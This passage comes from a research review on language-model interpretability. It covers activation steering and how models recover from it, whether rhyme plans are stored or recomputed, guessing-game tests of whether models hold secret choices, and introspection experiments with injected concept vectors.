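In a second test, with more data, the researchers added a vector that moves Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese and checked whether the most likely next token was Chinese. They compared the plain vector, the vector at the best single strength, and an adaptive method that sets the strength for each token so that the state lands at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. For reference, they also searched for the best strength for each token. The table gives percentages for 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. Tokens that belong to no language, such as punctuation, make up the remainder.

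| Strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, web | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector | 17.2 | 18.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Best single strength | 11.2 | 8.2 | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| Adaptive | 10.6 | 6.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Best for each token | 4.4 | 3.9 | 79.1 | 82.4 |

The adaptive method beat the best single strength in every column, and by more on the web pages, where the single strength had not been tuned. But most of the improvement over the plain vector came from tuning that single strength. The last row also shows that the slowest point of a basin is often not the best target for an edit. The ridges are a useful guide to how strong an edit must be, and the test supports the idea that the required strength differs from one state to the next. Because the test covers only the next token, it can't show whether a language switch would last.

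### Recalled facts and rhyme features

Jacopin found a threshold of this kind for facts but not for rhymes. To change a recalled fact, he added a multiple of the difference between the hidden states of two prompts. Below about 1.2 times that difference, the state returned to its original course within one or two layers. He reports absorption of 81 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B and 92 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. When he edited rhyme features, the effect grew in proportion to the strength of the edit up to about 15, then levelled off.

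If facts and rhymes really differ in this way, we could learn little from a failed edit to a fact, since later layers might have absorbed it, but more from a failed edit to a rhyme. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Jacopin measured the two differently. He tracked whether the hidden state returned for facts, and how far certain heads shifted their attention for rhymes. Attention can shift smoothly even when the output jumps.

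The edits also differed in how many layers they wrote to. He added the fact vector to the residual stream at one layer, so all later layers could work against it. A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to every later layer, and in Gemma he injected "around" from layer 22 through layer 25, the last layer. These edits were renewed at each layer, as a persistent edit is renewed at each token, so the model had little chance to undo them. A fairer test would be to add a rhyme vector once, at a middle layer, and follow the hidden state through the next few layers.

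Jacopin's threshold for facts is also larger than the natural difference between two prompts, so the model would undo an average difference added at its natural size. A complete swap should avoid this problem because it inserts a state that the model computed from real text, which should already lie in its own basin.

### Returning to the question while steering continues

Recovery over many tokens looks quite different from recovery within one pass. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability or organise a closet. They boosted a sparse autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic at every generated token, and set the strength for each feature so that the first attempt at an answer would score about 30 out of 100.

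In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a proper explanation. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to optics.

The 70-billion-parameter model restarted in only 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of them, a recovery rate of 3.8 per cent. Four smaller Llama and Gemma models stayed below 1 per cent. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. Steering with vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6 per cent, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

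The judge counted only explicit restarts, such as "let me try again", and not quiet drifts back to the question. The gap between models may also have more than one cause. The researchers steered the largest model at layer 33 of 80, after finding that this gave clearer recoveries than the layer on which the autoencoder was trained. They steered the smaller models 48 to 62 per cent of the way through the network, so the largest model had more layers left in which to offset the steering. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the layer in this way could introduce bias, and they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

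#### What starts the recovery

To test whether off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, the researchers gave the same model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers as the start of its own answer, with no steering. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the text, and about 95 per cent of those restarts improved the answer. In a steered comparison on the same questions, it restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of cases and improved its answer about half the time.

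So the model can detect the problem by reading what it has written, and steering makes the correction harder. The comparison rate of 2 to 3 per cent is lower than the headline 7.4 per cent because the test needed long stretches of off-topic text, which excluded answers that the model had corrected early. The researchers didn't keep the steered counts for each length, so the ratio between the two conditions is approximate.

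In a second test, the researchers examined what keeps the answer on topic after the restart, while steering continues. For 447 recoveries, they compared the text after the restart with two kinds of steered continuation. One kind had no text before it, and the other followed on-topic text that the model had written without steering, matched in length to the text after the restart.

| Condition, with steering on | Average relevance score |
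|---|---|
| No preceding text | 8.7 |
| After a matched on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| Text after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own correction raised it by 46. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, from internal features that the correction activates, or from the model using the push as a clue to what it should avoid.

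Selection could also explain part of the gap. A response counts as a recovery only if its last attempt scored higher than its first, so the texts in the bottom row had already succeeded once, while the continuations in the middle row were not filtered for success. A fair comparison would sample several new continuations from each restart phrase and score all of them.

#### Features that contribute to restarts

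The researchers then looked for features involved in restarting. They paired each question with its correct answer and with an answer to a different question, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the share of responses with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. First attempts scored about the same. Removing random features with similar activity instead gave rates of 7.9 and 4.2 per cent, and these increases over the original rates were within the margin of error.

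This is good evidence that the 26 features contribute to restarts in the original set of questions. About half of them were no more active on mismatched answers than on correct ones, so it isn't evidence of a single detector for going off topic. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 lowered the recovery rate from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, a fall of 24 per cent, which is less than the 30 to 45 per cent that the paper's text gives for these questions. Each condition had about 240 responses, so the comparison is between roughly 12 recoveries and 9, too few to confirm the effect.

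Three quarters of the restarts still happened after the features were removed. Other features may cause most restarts, or later layers may have compensated for the missing ones. The experiment therefore gives a lower limit on how much these features matter in ordinary runs.

#### Whether the model derives its task again

Wash-out can't explain these recoveries, because the researchers reapplied the steering at each new token. Self-repair within each pass may weaken the steering, but it would do so from the first token, so it doesn't explain why a model writes several sentences about body positions and then drops the topic. The model must get the original question from somewhere the steering hasn't reached, most obviously the prompt, since the researchers steered only the generated tokens.

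That still leaves two possibilities. The model may derive its response afresh at later tokens from the words of the question. Or it may have formed an outline of its answer at the last token of the prompt and use that stored plan at later tokens. The prefilling test can't distinguish these possibilities, because running the model again without steering rebuilds every state in the prompt, including any such outline.

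An experimenter could replace the states of the question's words with those from another question just before the restart, leave the last prompt token's state unchanged, and see which question the model goes back to. Replacing only the last prompt token's state would test whether the model relies on that token.

These findings also differ from evidence about planned words. A push towards body positions competes with the task but doesn't replace one stored ending with another, and the model can still see the question in the prompt, unlike the planned word "rabbit". The most relevant result for planning is that a model can, at least occasionally, keep to its goal despite a push at every token. If a persistent edit fails to change an ending, the prompt may therefore have counteracted it.

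### How repair can make a stored plan look unused

In the toy model, a plan stored entirely at the newline has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Blocking attention to the newline should lower the score from +1 to 0. If later layers restore 70 per cent of that drop, as in Chinchilla's middle layers, the score falls only to +0.7. The rhyme survives, and an experimenter who estimates the newline's weight from the drop would get 0.3 instead of 1.

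The problem is worse with a complete backup, where later tokens attend to the rhyme word whenever they get no rhyme from the newline. Blocking the newline then leaves the score at +1, exactly as if the model recomputed the rhyme at every token. Swapping the newline's state instead changes the score to −1, because the newline still supplies a rhyme and the backup isn't triggered.

Gemma 3 27B shows this combination. Blocking the newline left its rhyming intact, but swapping the newline's state usually changed the rhyme. The earlier weights of 0.4 and 0.6 explain both results, but so would a backup. An experimenter could test between them by swapping only the rhyme word's state after the newline has copied it. The score would fall to +0.2 with the weights but stay at +1 with a backup. Ma and Rui's count of rhymes can't separate the two explanations, but a logit difference could.

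Maar and colleagues found that the regeneration rate was highest when both positions were available. This favours the weights explanation, because a pure backup would make no difference while the newline was working.

Repair is a less convincing explanation for why editing the newline did nothing in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Ma and Rui replaced the newline's state at every layer, so no layer at that position could restore the original. Later tokens could still have offset the new rhyme, but a general tendency to resist edits would also have blocked edits at the rhyme word, and those did change the rhyme.

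Repair could hide a stored plan in these models only if it acted on the newline alone. For instance, the model might compare the newline's rhyme with the rhyme word and use the rhyme word when they disagree. It would then be deriving the rhyme from the prompt whenever it mattered. An experimenter could look for this comparison by swapping the newline's state and measuring whether the heads that read the rhyme word contribute more than before.

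## Whether a model can hold an unstated choice

A model that loses track of a planned rhyme can work it out again from the first line. When a user asks the model to think of a secret object for a guessing game, it can't recover its choice this way, because the request doesn't name the object. If the choice stays the same throughout the game, the model must have stored it somewhere, so the game seems to be a clean test of storage.

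### The twenty-questions argument

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe what happens when a person plays twenty questions with a chatbot:

1. The user asks the model to think of an object without naming it, and the model agrees.
2. The user asks yes-or-no questions, and the model answers them.
3. The user gives up and asks what the object was. The model names one that fits all its answers.
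4. The user has the software generate that last reply again. Sometimes the model names a different object, which also fits all the answers.

They argue that if the model had settled on an object at the start, the last step could not produce a different one. They picture the model as holding every object that fits the answers so far, with each new answer ruling some out. They report no measurements.

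If a model stored one object when it agreed to play a guessing game, its answers would depend on that object, and every regenerated reply should name it. If the model recomputed the object from the request, which doesn't specify one, its replies would vary unless it strongly favoured one object. If the earlier answers in the text constrained the choice, the replies would vary among the objects that fit those answers. Varied replies are therefore evidence against a single stored object, but identical replies could come from storage or from a strong preference that the model recomputes each time.

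Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tightens the argument. Suppose a model is asked to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and replies only "DONE". The experimenter always takes the most likely word until the final question and samples only the last reply. The model's hidden states depend only on the text, so after "DONE" they are the same in every game. Any variation in the number must therefore come from sampling the last reply, which means no game had its own number beforehand.

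Under this reasoning, the model could still store a choice that is the same in every game with the same text. The choice could also vary with the wording of the model's first reply, if "Ready!" led to one object and "Okay, I have one" to another. A consistent final answer doesn't prove that the choice existed earlier, since the final question adds new tokens and the model may select its most probable object only then.

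### Guessing a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a simpler game. The prompt asks the model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and a fixed reply says that it has done so. The user then asks whether the number is 1, or in a separate conversation whether it is 2, and so on. Each question was put to the model 200 times. An honest player with a number in mind would say yes to exactly one of the ten, so the probabilities of a yes should satisfy

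$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = 1$$

In 12 of the 17 models the sum was about 0.2 or less, including seven that denied every number and so had a sum of zero. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models answer no because they estimate how likely a guess is to be right, and any single guess among ten numbers is probably wrong.

Yes rates that sum to about 1 across the ten numbers aren't evidence of a stored number either. For one version of GPT-4o, the sum was 1.085. It said yes to 7 in 60.5 per cent of conversations, to 6 in 20 per cent, to 8 in 12.5 per cent, and to other numbers less often. But all these conversations were identical up to the question, so by Shkolnikov's argument the differences came from sampling the answer. If an experimenter asked about all ten numbers in ten copies of one conversation, these rates would give exactly one yes only about 49 per cent of the time.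 The model would deny every number about 24 per cent of the time and accept two or more about 27 per cent of the time.

The sum also changed with the range of numbers. For the same model, it was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from, 0.92 with seven and 0.08 with twenty. For a player who had picked a number, the sum would be 1 every time.

Models that reason at length before answering did no better as a group. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.64, but o4-mini scored 0.03. Because the experimenters wrote the first reply themselves, these models could not write down a number before the question arrived.

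### Contradictions and a number trick

Contradictions in a longer game can reveal that a model has not settled on a choice. Huang and colleagues asked two models to choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. A game ended when no object on the list fitted all the answers. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and finished 13.5 per cent of its games without a contradiction.

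The researchers then told GPT-4o at every question which object it had chosen. It still finished only 21 per cent of games, or 27.5 per cent when they also supplied the correct rankings of the objects. Since most games failed even when the model was told its object, the contradictions are a poor measure of whether it had stored one. Naming the object helped somewhat, particularly when the rankings were supplied, where it raised the share of finished games from 3 to 27.5 per cent.

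In a third test, the model must silently think of four numbers and carry out a card-trick routine on them. It repeats the list to make eight numbers, then moves some from the front to the end, which leaves the fourth and eighth numbers equal. It moves the first three into the middle, which brings the fourth to the front, and sets that number aside. The rest of the routine eliminates all the remaining numbers except the eighth. The model must then give the last number and the one it set aside, which should match.

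Without written reasoning, the 11 models that attempted the task gave matching numbers in 0 to 26 per cent of 150 trials. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 gave matching numbers in every trial and o3-mini in 96.7 per cent. Neither model needed a stored choice to do this, because the trick works for any four numbers. A reasoning model can invent them after the last question and work through the whole routine in writing. A model can also pass by answering 7 to both questions, and 7 appeared in about two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini.

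### Hangman with and without notes

Reasoning models can write a secret in their hidden reasoning, but chat software usually deletes that reasoning after each reply. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) compares models that lose their reasoning with models that keep it. The model hosts a game of hangman, and after four turns the experimenters copy the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they ask for the secret word. In the others, they ask whether the secret is a given candidate word. The five candidates all fit the game so far, and one is the word the model revealed in the first branch. The model passes if it confirms only that word and never gave it away during the game.

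The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed. In the last column, a separate step after each turn updates a short private note, which the model sees at the next turn.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Reasoning kept | Private note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 |

Shanahan and colleagues had proposed the same remedy, a hidden monologue in which the model records its object. Recording the choice helped less in a second game, where the model plays a patient with a secret illness. Even with its reasoning kept, Qwen3 32B passed only 16 per cent of these games, and it often revealed the illness.

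The smaller GPT-OSS model typically failed by denying every candidate, while the larger one often confirmed several words in hangman. In a November 2025 demonstration, a summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed it choosing "GALAXY" and drawing six blanks. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the word in the next summary was "JUNGLE", and the model answered no.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model relying on the public conversation alone can leave more than one secret possible and still answer consistently with the secret. Suppose the board shows six blanks and the user asks about the letter A. The right answer is yes for "galaxy" and no for "jungle". The conversation is the same in either case, so the model has a single probability of saying yes, which can't be both 1 and 0.

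The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same conversation. A model that always chose "jungle" after this prompt would answer no every time, and the user still couldn't tell which word it was. Like Shkolnikov's argument, the proof therefore rules out a secret that varies between identical conversations, but it doesn't rule out one that the model always chooses. The models did have favourite words, such as "planet" for GPT-OSS 120B and "apple" for Qwen3 235B. But they rarely stayed consistent when their reasoning was deleted, so having a favourite word wasn't enough to guide their answers.

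Hangman with deleted reasoning also tests the software as much as the model, because the software recomputes the hidden states of the earlier replies from the text that remains. This removes any trace of "galaxy" from the states of the six blanks. An experimenter could look for such a trace by keeping the blanks' original keys and values and blocking attention to the reasoning. If the model still confirmed "galaxy" and rejected "jungle", the states at the blanks would have stored the word.

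### A forced word that the model accepts as its own

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, gives evidence that models do consult earlier states. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then prefilled the answer, inserting an unrelated word such as "bread" in place of the model's own reply. When he asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

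Lindsey saw two ways a model could tell whether it had intended a word forced into its reply. It could recompute what it would have said by processing the original text again, or it could use the prediction it had formed before the reply. To distinguish them, he added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the forced word and left the text unchanged. He had made the vector by taking the model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words.

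With the vector added, the model more often claimed it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes invented a reason. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 when Lindsey added the vector slightly over halfway through the network. Adding the vector to the later question, after the forced word, had no similar effect. Lindsey also compared the matching vector with vectors for random words, so a general disturbance of the model's state doesn't explain the result.

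The text was the same with and without the vector, so a model using only the words would have given the same verdict both times. The later judgement must have drawn on the edited states, but those states may not amount to a stored intention. If the edit also affected the states for the sentence the model had read, the model might have recomputed its likely response from a sentence that now seemed to be about bread. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but it could do that and still mistake the sentence's subject. Editing only the last token before the reply would be a better test.

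The experiment also tests only adding an intention, not removing one. The reverse test would take a word that the model chose freely, erase the prediction of that word from the earlier states, and ask the model whether it had meant to say the word. If the model said it had not, that would be evidence that its ordinary judgements about what it meant depend on the stored prediction.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a related design on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers add a concept vector in the middle third of the model's layers while it processes the first turn, then remove the vector. The words of that turn are fixed, so when the model detects the injection in the second turn, it can rely only on the keys and values saved from the first.

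Models can detect a change in their internal state more easily than they can identify its content. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models can notice that a concept has been injected into their activations without reliably identifying it, and often guess a common, concrete word instead. Similarly, a model that silently chose the word "galaxy" might hold a trace of that choice in its cache but be unable to use it to answer questions about the word's letters consistently.

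How the model decides whether a reply was its own may also depend on the question. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, report that models explicitly recognise a prefilled reply through a mechanism that becomes active only just before they give their verdict. On that account, the model need not keep a running record of the words it intended, because it can compare the prefilled words with its earlier states once someone asks.

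### Choices that the prompt settles

The failures in these games are weak evidence of whether models store a planned rhyme. The games require a choice that the text doesn't determine, so hidden states can't hold it. A rhyme plan needs no information beyond the text. Given "grab it", the model can compute the same candidate endings at the newline every time, and again at a later token.

A model could therefore fail every hangman game and still store its rhymes. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to store them at the newline. A model that always gives the same ending could still be recomputing it, and the largest Qwen and Llama models seem to recompute theirs from the rhyme word. Regenerating a reply can't show whether a model stores or recomputes its choice, but editing the model's activations at one position can.

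Many choices, such as the topic of an open-ended reply, fall between a secret number and a rhyme. G. and Lindsey found that models trained to act as assistants largely settle the topic before the first word, while models without that training don't. Starting the reply on a different topic made the assistant models less certain of their next words. The prompt allows many topics, but training has left these models with a strong preference, so regenerated replies would mostly be on the same topic. These results are evidence of an early preference, though a model could still derive the topic again at later tokens.

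Other choices may form later. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), models answer from one of two documents that support different answers. A probe on a Qwen model's states while it formed the answer identified which document the model was using, with a score of 0.994 out of 1. Probes at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the response did much worse. The model may therefore not settle on one of the two answers until it is about to write it, though the earlier states could also hold the choice in a form those probes missed.

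A model can narrow the possible endings of a couplet early and choose between them later. At the newline before the second line of the carrot couplet, Claude represents both "rabbit" and "habit". If it regenerated the second line many times from that same state, some lines might end in "rabbit" and others in "habit". The state would still be a stored plan, but the words sampled along the way would determine the ending.
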